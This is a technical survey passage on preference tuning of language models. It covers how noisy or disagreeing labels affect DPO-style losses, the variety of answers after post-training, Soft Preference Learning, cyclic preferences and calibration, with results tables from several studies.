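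The PPO results fit less well, because smoothing should have made the policy less decisive but improved the average instead. DPO's average also varied during training, falling to 0.72 after 400 steps before recovering to 0.88.

For every method trained on noisy labels except robust DPO, the standard deviation is close to the largest possible for its average. This happens when nearly every review scores close to 0 or close to 1, so these standard deviations add little to the averages and are not a good measure of randomness.

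The spread is also measured across reviews with different openings, so it can reflect differences between openings rather than randomness. A model that always wrote a positive review for 88% of the openings and always a negative one for the rest would have a standard deviation of 0.32 and no randomness. A model can also be random without any spread in its scores. Robust DPO's score never varied, but the wording of its reviews could have varied widely. Measuring randomness would require sampling the same opening many times and comparing the reviews.

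A test with different sampling temperatures gives slightly more direct evidence about randomness. Higher temperatures make a model choose improbable tokens more often, so a policy that strongly favors some tokens over others should keep its score better. Robust DPO and robust PPO earned the highest rewards in their respective groups across the temperatures that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried.

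They then used HH-RLHF, whose true flip rate is unknown. They tried assumed rates from 10% to 40% for robust DPO, found that 10% gave the best results, and trained conservative DPO with the same rate. The table shows how much each method raised the win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, compared with the model before preference tuning.

| Method | GPT-2-large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 18.34% | 39.16% |
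| DPO | 22.20% | 45.78% |
| Robust DPO | 24.32% | 51.20% |

The order again matches the targets. The comparison somewhat favors robust DPO, since the researchers chose the assumed noise rate that suited it. The best rate was far below the 39% of HH-RLHF labels that an automatic check flagged as possible errors. If much of the disagreement in this dataset is sincere or comes from near-ties, a large correction would overshoot, which may be why the small one worked best.

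### Other experiments with added flips

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on newer models and searched for the best settings for each. They flipped an extra 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF and in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and had GPT-5 judge the tuned models against the same models before preference tuning. These are the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% | 20% | 40% | TL;DR, 0% | 20% | 40% |
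|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% |
| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Unbiased DPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

Losses that sharpen the split did well here, and smoothing helped little or not at all. But more decisive losses didn't always have higher win rates. IPO beat DPO in every column, even though its target is much milder at the same coefficient and it had come last on the film reviews. The two losses may have had very different coefficients at their best settings, and avoiding extreme margins may improve answers for reasons unrelated to the odds between them.

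In the same study, Wang and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 20 answers, a test that depends only on how the model orders the answers. In theory, the conservative and robust corrections change the size of reward gaps but not their order, so they should not affect this test. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average win rates were almost the same, at 75.5% with the ordinary loss and 75.7% with both the conservative and robust losses. The unbiased loss reached 79.4%. It has the same target as the robust loss, so the gain probably comes from its weak response to labels that contradict the model.

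Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study how often a model trained on noisy labels with DPO, IPO or SLiC favors the right answer on new examples. They analyze training runs that stop after a limited number of steps. If the two kinds of examples lie far apart in the model's internal representation, and there are enough of them, accuracy stays close to perfect until the share of flipped labels approaches 50%. If the two kinds overlap, accuracy starts falling at a much lower share.

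They checked this on Llama-3.1-8B with statements that do or don't fit a given attitude, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. As noise increased, accuracy held up longer for the attitude whose examples were further apart. An instruction-tuned version of the model was more robust to noise than the base version, and a smaller model was less robust. But accuracy here measures only whether the margin has the right sign. Margins could shrink by 80% without making any correct answer wrong, so a model could stay accurate under label noise and still become much less decisive.

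Im and Li also consider noise that depends on how close the answers are. A labeler chooses A with probability $\sigma((r_A - r_B)/\omega)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the true rewards and a larger $\omega$ makes the choice more random. This divides every log-odds by $\omega$, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying $\beta$ by $\omega$. If real labeling noise works this way, a developer who tunes $\beta$ has already corrected for it and doesn't need a special loss.

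The main language-model experiments in all of these papers measure reward, win rate or ranking accuracy, not output entropy or calibration. The nearest substitute is the policy probabilities in the toy problems, which confirm what the formulas imply about decisiveness, but only for a handful of possible answers.

### Training on the split itself

If a dataset records that 74% of people preferred A, the loss can use that figure directly as a soft label $\hat p$, the estimated share who prefer A. In conservative DPO, $\hat p$ replaces the fixed target $1-\hat\varepsilon$ for each pair, so the fitted preference reproduces the split without shrinking it a second time.

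*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes multiplying the margin by $2\hat p - 1$ instead:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(2\hat p-1)\,m\big)$$

An even split then has no effect on training, and a clear majority has nearly its full effect. For a 74/26 split, both methods start with the same push of 0.24. When the fitted preference reaches 74%, conservative DPO's push falls to zero, while the geometric loss still pushes at three quarters of its initial strength. The geometric loss has no finite target for the margin, whatever the size of the majority, so the soft label only controls how fast the margin grows.

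The researchers tuned PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with soft labels from a larger one. They compared the tuned model's plans with GPT-4's on a dataset of plans for everyday tasks. Geometric averaging won 72.4% of comparisons, DPO 66.2% and conservative DPO only 35.7%. Yet conservative DPO was the most accurate on average at predicting which of two plans the larger model would prefer. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between modeling preferences and writing good text. They sampled at a temperature of zero, so conservative DPO's low win rate must come from its most probable answers being worse, not from random choices among answers.

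An example with 100 possible answers in a row illustrates the mismatch. The reward rises steadily along the row, and the training answers cluster around two points. Conservative DPO fitted the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy was most likely to give an answer from the low-reward cluster. The policies from DPO and geometric averaging shifted toward higher-reward answers. Conservative DPO's result is expected, because the policy formula in this example uses $\beta = 1$, which keeps the policy close to the training answers. A smaller $\beta$ would also have moved the policy's most likely answer toward higher rewards.

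This study also tracked the gap in implied reward between preferred and rejected answers, which is $\beta$ times the margin and so is directly related to how decisive the model is. DPO widened the gap sharply, while geometric averaging limited its growth. But the soft labels came from the probabilities that one model gave to the words for each choice, so they measure that model's confidence rather than how much a group of people disagrees.

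### Correcting labels one at a time

The losses so far assume one noise rate for the whole dataset or need a soft label for each pair. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead uses the model's margin to estimate whether each label is right, reversed or a tie. After a period of ordinary DPO training, it compares each pair's margin with the recent average. If the margin strongly supports the label, the loss reinforces the label. If the margin strongly contradicts it, the loss mostly trains toward the opposite choice. A margin near the average counts as evidence of a tie, and the loss then pulls the margin toward zero, where the model's odds between the two responses match the reference model's. Each pair gets a mixture of the three treatments, and the correction is stronger when one of them clearly dominates.

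They flipped some of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model, and measured win rates against a DPO model trained without added flips. On Vicuna, a set of 80 test questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B won 66.9% of comparisons with 5% of labels flipped and 61.9% with 30% flipped. With so few questions, differences of several points between flip rates could be chance. The comparisons used greedy decoding, which removes sampling randomness from the results.

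The weights the method assigned were only rough estimates of label noise. As added flips rose from 5% to 30%, the average weight on "reversed" rose from 0.27 to 0.47 for Qwen2.5-7B, but even at 5% it was far above the share of flipped labels. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights are training signals, not proof that a given label is wrong.

On MultiPref, the method's average weight on "tie" was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divided ones and 0.100 for pairs that most people called a tie, so it detects human disagreement only weakly.

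Labelers who sincerely disagree with the majority are a harder problem for this approach. Once a model has learned that 74% of labelers favor longer answers, a label for a shorter one contradicts its margin and looks reversed. If the method corrected all such labels, the model would in effect train on a unanimous dataset, and its margin would have no finite target. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that early errors can reinforce themselves, and they limit this with the initial period of ordinary DPO and the cautious weighting. Those safeguards help when the model is wrong about what the majority prefers, but they do little to protect the labels of a minority that the model has correctly identified.

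## How varied the answers of preference-tuned models are

Researchers usually find that models vary their answers less after preference tuning than before, whereas answers would vary more if labeler noise turned into randomness. However, much of the drop in variety happens before training uses any preference labels.

Most of these studies sample several answers to the same prompt, turn each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and average the distance between pairs of embeddings. Unlike output entropy, this average stays small when only the wording varies.

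### Variety after each training stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that its developers released after each training stage: supervised fine-tuning (in which the model imitates example answers), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, made a similar comparison for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, which they asked to continue poems. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

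| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |
| Tulu 3, poems | 46% | 24% | – |

Preference labels can explain only the variety lost during DPO, which was large for Instruct and Tulu 3 but small for Think. Think had learned from answers by two teacher models and had little variety left to lose. Instruct's examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the training data largely determines when variety disappears.

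Other work attributes more of the loss of variety to DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, produced answers that all meant the same thing. The breadth of the fine-tuning data could explain why the studies differ.

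RL-Zero was trained without fine-tuning, DPO, or a KL penalty. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives only top-scoring answers, yet RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety. One likely reason is that a checkable reward gives every correct answer the same score, so it doesn't favor any one of them. RL-Zero was also much less reliable, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

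Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, and losing those removes nothing useful. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss remained on math problems, 83% on a test of following instructions, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

Stories are different, because they have no correct answer. For each prompt, 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, while 16 from the final Think or Instruct model contained about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. The tuned models' stories became more varied in wording but more similar in content. Think's score for variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

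These results agree with an earlier finding by Kirk and colleagues (2024). As Karouzos and colleagues summarize it, RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts.

None of these comparisons isolates labeler noise. The same DPO run on cleaner labels might have reduced variety even more, as the odds formula predicts. Testing this would require training the same model on clean and noisy labels and sampling both versions repeatedly. Olmo 3 is also an imperfect test of human disagreement because a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs used to train Instruct.

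### Similar answers from different models

Different models also tend to give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models and sampled 50 answers per prompt from each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but these pairs only give a sense of the scale, because answers to the same prompt share a topic.

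The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly produced versions of "time is a river", while a smaller group compared time to a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models on average.

A sampling method designed to increase variety helped only a little. It drops tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one, so the temperature can be set higher. Even at a temperature of 2, 61% of answer pairs from the same model had a similarity above 0.8.

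Jiang and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they suggest that developers may share training data or train on text from each other's models. Preference tuning could also contribute if reward models rank answers similarly and a small $\beta$ pushes each policy toward its top-ranked answer. The study doesn't compare the models with their untuned versions, so it can't separate these causes.

### Soft Preference Learning

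A more direct way to test the explanation by the power $1/\beta$ is to change the exponent and see whether variety returns. Slocum and colleagues did this with Soft Preference Learning. Their method gives the two parts of the KL penalty, the entropy term and the pull toward the reference model, separate weights:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

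Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, $\alpha$ weights the entropy, and $\beta$ now weights only the reference term. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the standard objective.

Dividing everything by $\alpha$ leaves entropy with a weight of one, plus the average of $r/\alpha + (\beta/\alpha)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. An objective of this form is highest when each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of the quantity being averaged:

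$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

For two answers, the policy's odds are the labelers' odds raised to the power $1/\alpha$, multiplied by the reference odds raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. The next table applies this formula to the 74/26 split from the running example, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1.

| Entropy weight $\alpha$ | B's share, even reference | B's share, reference favors B by 1,000 to 1 |
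|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 1 in 35,000 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% |
| 1 | 26% | 41% |

The policy reproduces the split when $\alpha = 1$ and the reference model gives the answers equal probability. If the reference model favors one answer, the policy keeps some of that tilt.

When $\beta$ is small, label noise has little visible effect on how random a model's answers are. Raising the entropy weight in Soft Preference Learning makes that effect visible again, as raising $\beta$ does under the standard objective.

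#### How it differs from sampling temperature

The new optimum equals the DPO optimum with every answer's probability raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and then rescaled. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ therefore acts as a temperature on complete answers, whereas ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, without accounting for the tokens that follow.

The difference can change which answer is most probable. Suppose a model starts an answer with word P 60% of the time and Q 40% of the time. After P, the best continuation has a probability of 50%, and 50 poor ones have 1% each. After Q, the best continuation has 70% and the only other has 30%. The best answer starting with P has a total probability of 30%, slightly higher than the 28% for the best answer starting with Q.

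Sampling tokens at a temperature of 2 raises the probability of the many poor continuations after P, so the best P answer falls to 7% while the best Q answer stays at 27%. Applying a temperature of 2 to complete answers lowers both to about 10%, with the P answer still slightly ahead. Both methods make poor answers more common, but only applying the temperature to complete answers preserves the ranking.

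#### Effects on variety

Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on HH-RLHF, once with DPO and once with Soft Preference Learning, using $\beta = 0.1$. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of variety against three measures of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature in all nine combinations. In six of the nine, it also beat every other sampling method they tried.

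When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model often named the doctor Amelia. Raising the token temperature to 1.4 produced other names but also strings of non-words. At $\alpha/\beta = 2$, the new method produced similar variety with far fewer non-words. On 60 political statements, both the higher temperature and the new method made the model's stance vary more from one answer to the next.

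#### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

Variety is useful when a model can attempt a problem many times and a checker can identify a correct answer. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem where 60% of preferred solutions use one method and 40% use another. If only the second method works, a policy that always uses the first will fail on every attempt.

They tested this with a version of Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on the harder MATH dataset. GSM8K is easy for current models but was not for this one. The table shows the share of problems in the hardest group that at least one attempt solved.

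| Method | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 128 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.43% | 48.75% | 0.86% | 27.99% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 1.24% | 54.07% | 0.85% | 30.62% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha/\beta = 1.1$ | 1.24% | 58.34% | 0.78% | 29.16% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha/\beta = 1.2$ | 0.91% | 43.07% | 0.85% | 31.91% |

More varied models did slightly worse on the first attempt but usually better after 128, partly because 30% to 40% of DPO's 128 final answers duplicated earlier ones. But the best ratio differed between the datasets, and on GSM8K, raising the ratio from 1.1 to 1.2 turned a gain over DPO into a loss. When the researchers combined each method with the sampling rule that drops improbable tokens, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems.

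Greater variety lowered accuracy on easier problems. DPO solved 34% of easy GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 24% for Soft Preference Learning at a ratio of 1.1.

#### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

The team also compared the probabilities that models gave to options A to D with how often those options were correct. On TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, DPO worsened the model's calibration. Raising $\alpha/\beta$ reduced the calibration error, eventually to below its level before preference tuning, while accuracy stayed close to DPO's. Ratios slightly above 1 improved both accuracy and calibration.

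#### What the intervention tests

The experiments confirm that the training objective affects variety. They give less support to the exact formula, because any bonus for entropy should make answers more varied. Slocum and colleagues didn't check whether the odds between answers followed labelers' odds raised to the power $1/\alpha$. They also didn't vary the label noise, although they suggest noise may be one reason quality fell at high entropy weights.

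### A shared taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that the preference data itself reduces variety because labelers prefer familiar text. They call this *typicality bias* and connect it to psychological findings that people like things they have seen before and more readily believe text that is easy to read. If labelers share this taste, their agreement could narrow the range of a model's answers even when the answers are equally good.

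They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under the base model. The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + w \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $w$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+w/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

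Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the reference model produces the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. If labelers have no bias toward the more common joke, they split evenly and the policy stays at 60/40. With a bias of $w = \beta$, training squares the reference odds and raises the first joke's share to 69%.

To estimate $w$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer with equal correctness scores. Answers to which a base model assigned a higher probability were more likely to get the higher helpfulness score, and the estimate of $w$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

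This may explain less than the estimates suggest, for two reasons. First, equally correct answers can differ in quality, and a clearer answer could be both more helpful and more probable. Second, the estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, 0.57 per token becomes a $w$ of only 0.0057. The exponent on the reference model is then 1.06 at $\beta = 0.1$, a mild effect, or 1.57 at $\beta = 0.01$.

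#### Evidence that separates the two explanations

The typicality formula also contains $1/\beta$, so a small $\beta$ amplifies typicality bias along with any other majority preference. The success of Soft Preference Learning is therefore consistent with both explanations. If typicality is the main cause, however, preference tuning should make answers more predictable to other language models, whereas amplification alone should favor whatever most labelers prefer, even if it is unfamiliar.

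In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories after each training stage, and measured how well the other family's base model predicted each token. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising than its base model's, but after DPO they were only 7.0% less surprising. For Zephyr, the reductions were 24.9% and 24.0%. DPO therefore made the stories slightly less predictable to an outside model, although each family's own final model predicted them better.

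The researchers also asked every version which of two stories was better. By their best estimates, tuning never raised a model's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. Because they used only ten writing prompts, they couldn't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

Both results are evidence against typicality bias being the main effect of DPO in these models. They don't show that human labelers lack the bias, because the judges were models and a language model also produced Zephyr's preference labels.

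*Verbalized Sampling* is named after a prompting method that provides weaker evidence. The prompt requests several answers at once, each with a probability, instead of one answer at a time. On the poem task, the model kept about 67% of the base model's variety after DPO when prompted this way, compared with 24% for an ordinary request. Tuned models can therefore still produce a wide range of answers, but this result doesn't explain why they normally give a narrower one.

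The stated probabilities may not matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for all the answers worked about as well as one that also asked for probabilities. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones after the plain request and 87% after the request that included probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92% and 94%, respectively.

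A stronger test would use preference pairs whose two answers are equally probable under the reference model. The labels would then carry little information about typicality, so if the trained model still lost variety, the cause would have to be something other than typicality.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Disagreement can make a random policy the best choice when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose labelers rank three answers as follows:

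| Share of labelers | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 40% | B, C, A |
| 35% | C, A, B |
| 25% | A, B, C |

Labelers might prefer answer A to B by 60 to 40, B to C by 65 to 35, and C to A by 75 to 25. Whichever of the three a model always gives, a majority would prefer another.

A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of answers gives C the highest score. If the reference policy gives all three answers equal probability, the trained policy with $\beta = 0.1$ produces C in 65% of samples, B in 33% and A in 2%. With $\beta = 0.01$, it produces C in 99.9% of samples, although 65% of labelers prefer B to C.

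Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats training as a game between two policies instead of reducing preferences to one score per answer. A policy wins when labelers would prefer its answer to the other's. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of the three answers. Each answer must tie with the mixture. Otherwise some answer would beat the mixture, and an opponent could win by always giving it. A's win rate is 10 points above 50% against B and 25 points below 50% against C, so A ties with the mixture if $0.10\,b = 0.25\,c$. B ties if $0.15\,c = 0.10\,a$. Since the probabilities add up to one, the mixture gives A in 30% of samples, B in 50% and C in 20%, and C then ties as well.

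This randomness doesn't come from labeling errors. If 20% of labels were flipped at random, every advantage would shrink by 40%, but the equations would have the same solution. Without a cycle, the best policy usually doesn't randomize. If A beats every rival by 51 to 49, the best policy always gives A. These results assume there is no KL penalty, because a penalty would pull the policy toward the reference model.

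The mixture also doesn't match the shares of people who rank each answer first, which are 25%, 40% and 35%. Slocum and colleagues note that such methods represent preferences proportionally only under some conditions and require complicated training with several interacting agents.

### When matching the split is useful

A model whose answers match the split among labelers keeps minority tastes and opinions but also copies labeling errors, so whether it should match the split depends on the prompt. Readers who prefer concise poems and readers who prefer elaborate ones both get something they enjoy if the model writes some of each, but a model that sometimes gives the wrong medical dose would harm some patients.

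Losing variety doesn't necessarily correct errors. On TruthfulQA, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the most common answer tended to be the misconception the question was designed to test. Similarly, a small $\beta$ removes labeling mistakes only when most of the labels are right.

More varied answers also don't necessarily represent viewpoints better. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model's answers could differ greatly while leaving out a viewpoint, or sound similar yet include every important position. Readers can't tell from the study's embedding distances which views have disappeared.

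### Predicting annotator disagreement

A tuned model might be able to predict that people will disagree even if its own answers rarely vary. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2. They used models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1.

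The researchers either prompted the model to estimate what share of annotators would choose a label, or prompted it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. The direct estimates were closer to the real shares than the counts were in 92.5% of 120 comparisons on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on items with strong disagreement. Repeated sampling was better at identifying the majority label. The models therefore had some information about disagreement that their sampled answers didn't show.

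*Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work in which tuned models kept giving one answer when asked to draw at random from a distribution, even though they could describe the distribution correctly. This tendency grew worse at every stage of post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the problem to instruction-focused training and finds that it is present in the models' token probabilities.

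Even the models' stated predictions of labeler disagreement were weak for chatbot preferences. On randomly chosen HelpSteer2 pairs, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement (where 1 is perfect) averaged 0.14 for ordinary tuned models answering directly and 0.18 when they reasoned first. The best model reached 0.23. Small models that Ni and colleagues trained on human labels scored 0.02 or below, although they outperformed the large models at predicting disagreement about emotion labels.

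Where annotators disagreed strongly, one of these small models had an average error of 9 percentage points on HelpSteer2, compared with 18 for the best large model. This is weak evidence that the small model can recognize disagreement, because the researchers selected only items where the minority's share was between a third and a half. A model that always predicted 50% would be off by 10 points when two of five annotators dissented, and by at most 17 points on any of these items.

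Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary tuned models in 82% of comparisons on items that strongly divided annotators, and longer reasoning rarely helped. The researchers read 40 cases where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. R1 usually treated the guidelines as if all annotators would apply them in the same way, while V3 took more account of differences in annotators' backgrounds.

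## Calibration before and after preference tuning

Language models are often well calibrated before preference tuning and overconfident afterwards. This is surprising because preference labels contain many errors, and random errors in training labels usually make a classifier underconfident.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are correct. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

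$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins (often ten), and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 15 points too confident |
| 60% | 40 | 26 (65%) | 5 points too unsure |

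The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points, but it doesn't show the direction of the errors. This model's average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 71%, so it is overconfident by 7 points overall.

A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that ECE depends on how researchers choose the bins, so small differences between studies mean little.

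### Matching the truth or matching the labelers

A model can match the split among labelers without being calibrated to the truth. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calibrates reward models to preferences. It groups pairs of answers by the model's predicted preference and replaces each group's prediction with the share of pairs in which labelers preferred the first answer. After this correction, a prediction of 74% means that labelers prefer the first answer in about 74% of such pairs, even if that answer is usually wrong.

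Suppose labelers split 74/26 between two answers on many factual questions, and the majority is right on 95% of them. A policy that reproduces the split gives the majority's answer a probability of 74%, so it is underconfident by 21 points. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer nearly 100%, so it is overconfident by about 5 points. If the majority is right on 80% of the questions, the first policy is underconfident by 6 points and the second is overconfident by about 20. Amplifying a 74/26 majority therefore worsens calibration only if the majority is right less than 87% of the time.

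### Wrong labels in ordinary classification

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the labeled answer. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in the recorded labels. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the loss on an easy question is lowest when the classifier gives 80% confidence, even though its top answer is almost always right.

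Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured this effect in a small model that reads a message and a question with several named options, then gives each option a probability without writing any text. They trained it on 2,818 messages that a language model had written and labeled, after replacing some of the labels with wrong ones. They then tested it on 1,065 new messages whose labels they had left unchanged. The average confidence in the table is the accuracy plus their reported gap.

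| Wrong labels added | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

Every noisy run was underconfident. Confidence fell about as much as the loss predicts. Scaling the clean model's 93.5% confidence by the share of correct labels would give 84%, 75% and 56% at the three levels of random noise. Accuracy fell much less, because scattered errors rarely outnumber the correct labels on similar messages. At 10% noise, ECE was slightly lower than with clean labels, because the model was less underconfident than the clean model was overconfident.

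Confusable errors always replaced the right option with the wrong option to which cleanly trained models assigned the highest probability. At the same error rate, they reduced accuracy more than random errors did, but left confidence about the same. Consistent errors therefore cause less underconfidence, and if they became the majority, they could make a model confidently wrong.

Each noisy result comes from a single run. The training software also adjusted the model's confidence using a sample with the same share of wrong labels, which would lower confidence by itself. Khan and Misri didn't separate this from the effect of training on wrong labels.

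Developers sometimes produce a similar effect on purpose. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) used label smoothing to make two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, less certain. This improved their calibration on text unlike their training data. Conservative DPO applies the same technique to preference labels.

Preference labelers often agree with each other between 60% and 77% of the time. If preference tuning worked like classification, labels this noisy should leave models very underconfident.

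### Measurements of tuned models

GPT-4 is the best-known example of calibration getting worse after post-training. OpenAI measured the probabilities the model gave to options A to D on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Before post-training, these probabilities closely matched how often each option was correct. Afterwards, they matched much less well. Post-training included both RLHF and rewards from rule-based classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human labels.

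A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a helpful and harmless RLHF policy also looked very miscalibrated. Sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several independent tests. This divides the log-odds between options by 2.5, so with two options, a confidence of 99% becomes about 86%.

A single temperature would exactly undo the effect of tuning if tuning had raised all the original probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaled them. The formula for the optimal policy gives this result when an answer's reward rises in proportion to its log-probability under the reference model. According to the paper, more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't repair.

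#### Four open models and a repair

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all four letters. All four models were overconfident. The table shows their ECE as released and after three attempted repairs.

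| Model | As released | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 19.0% | 2.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 18.7% | 6.5% |

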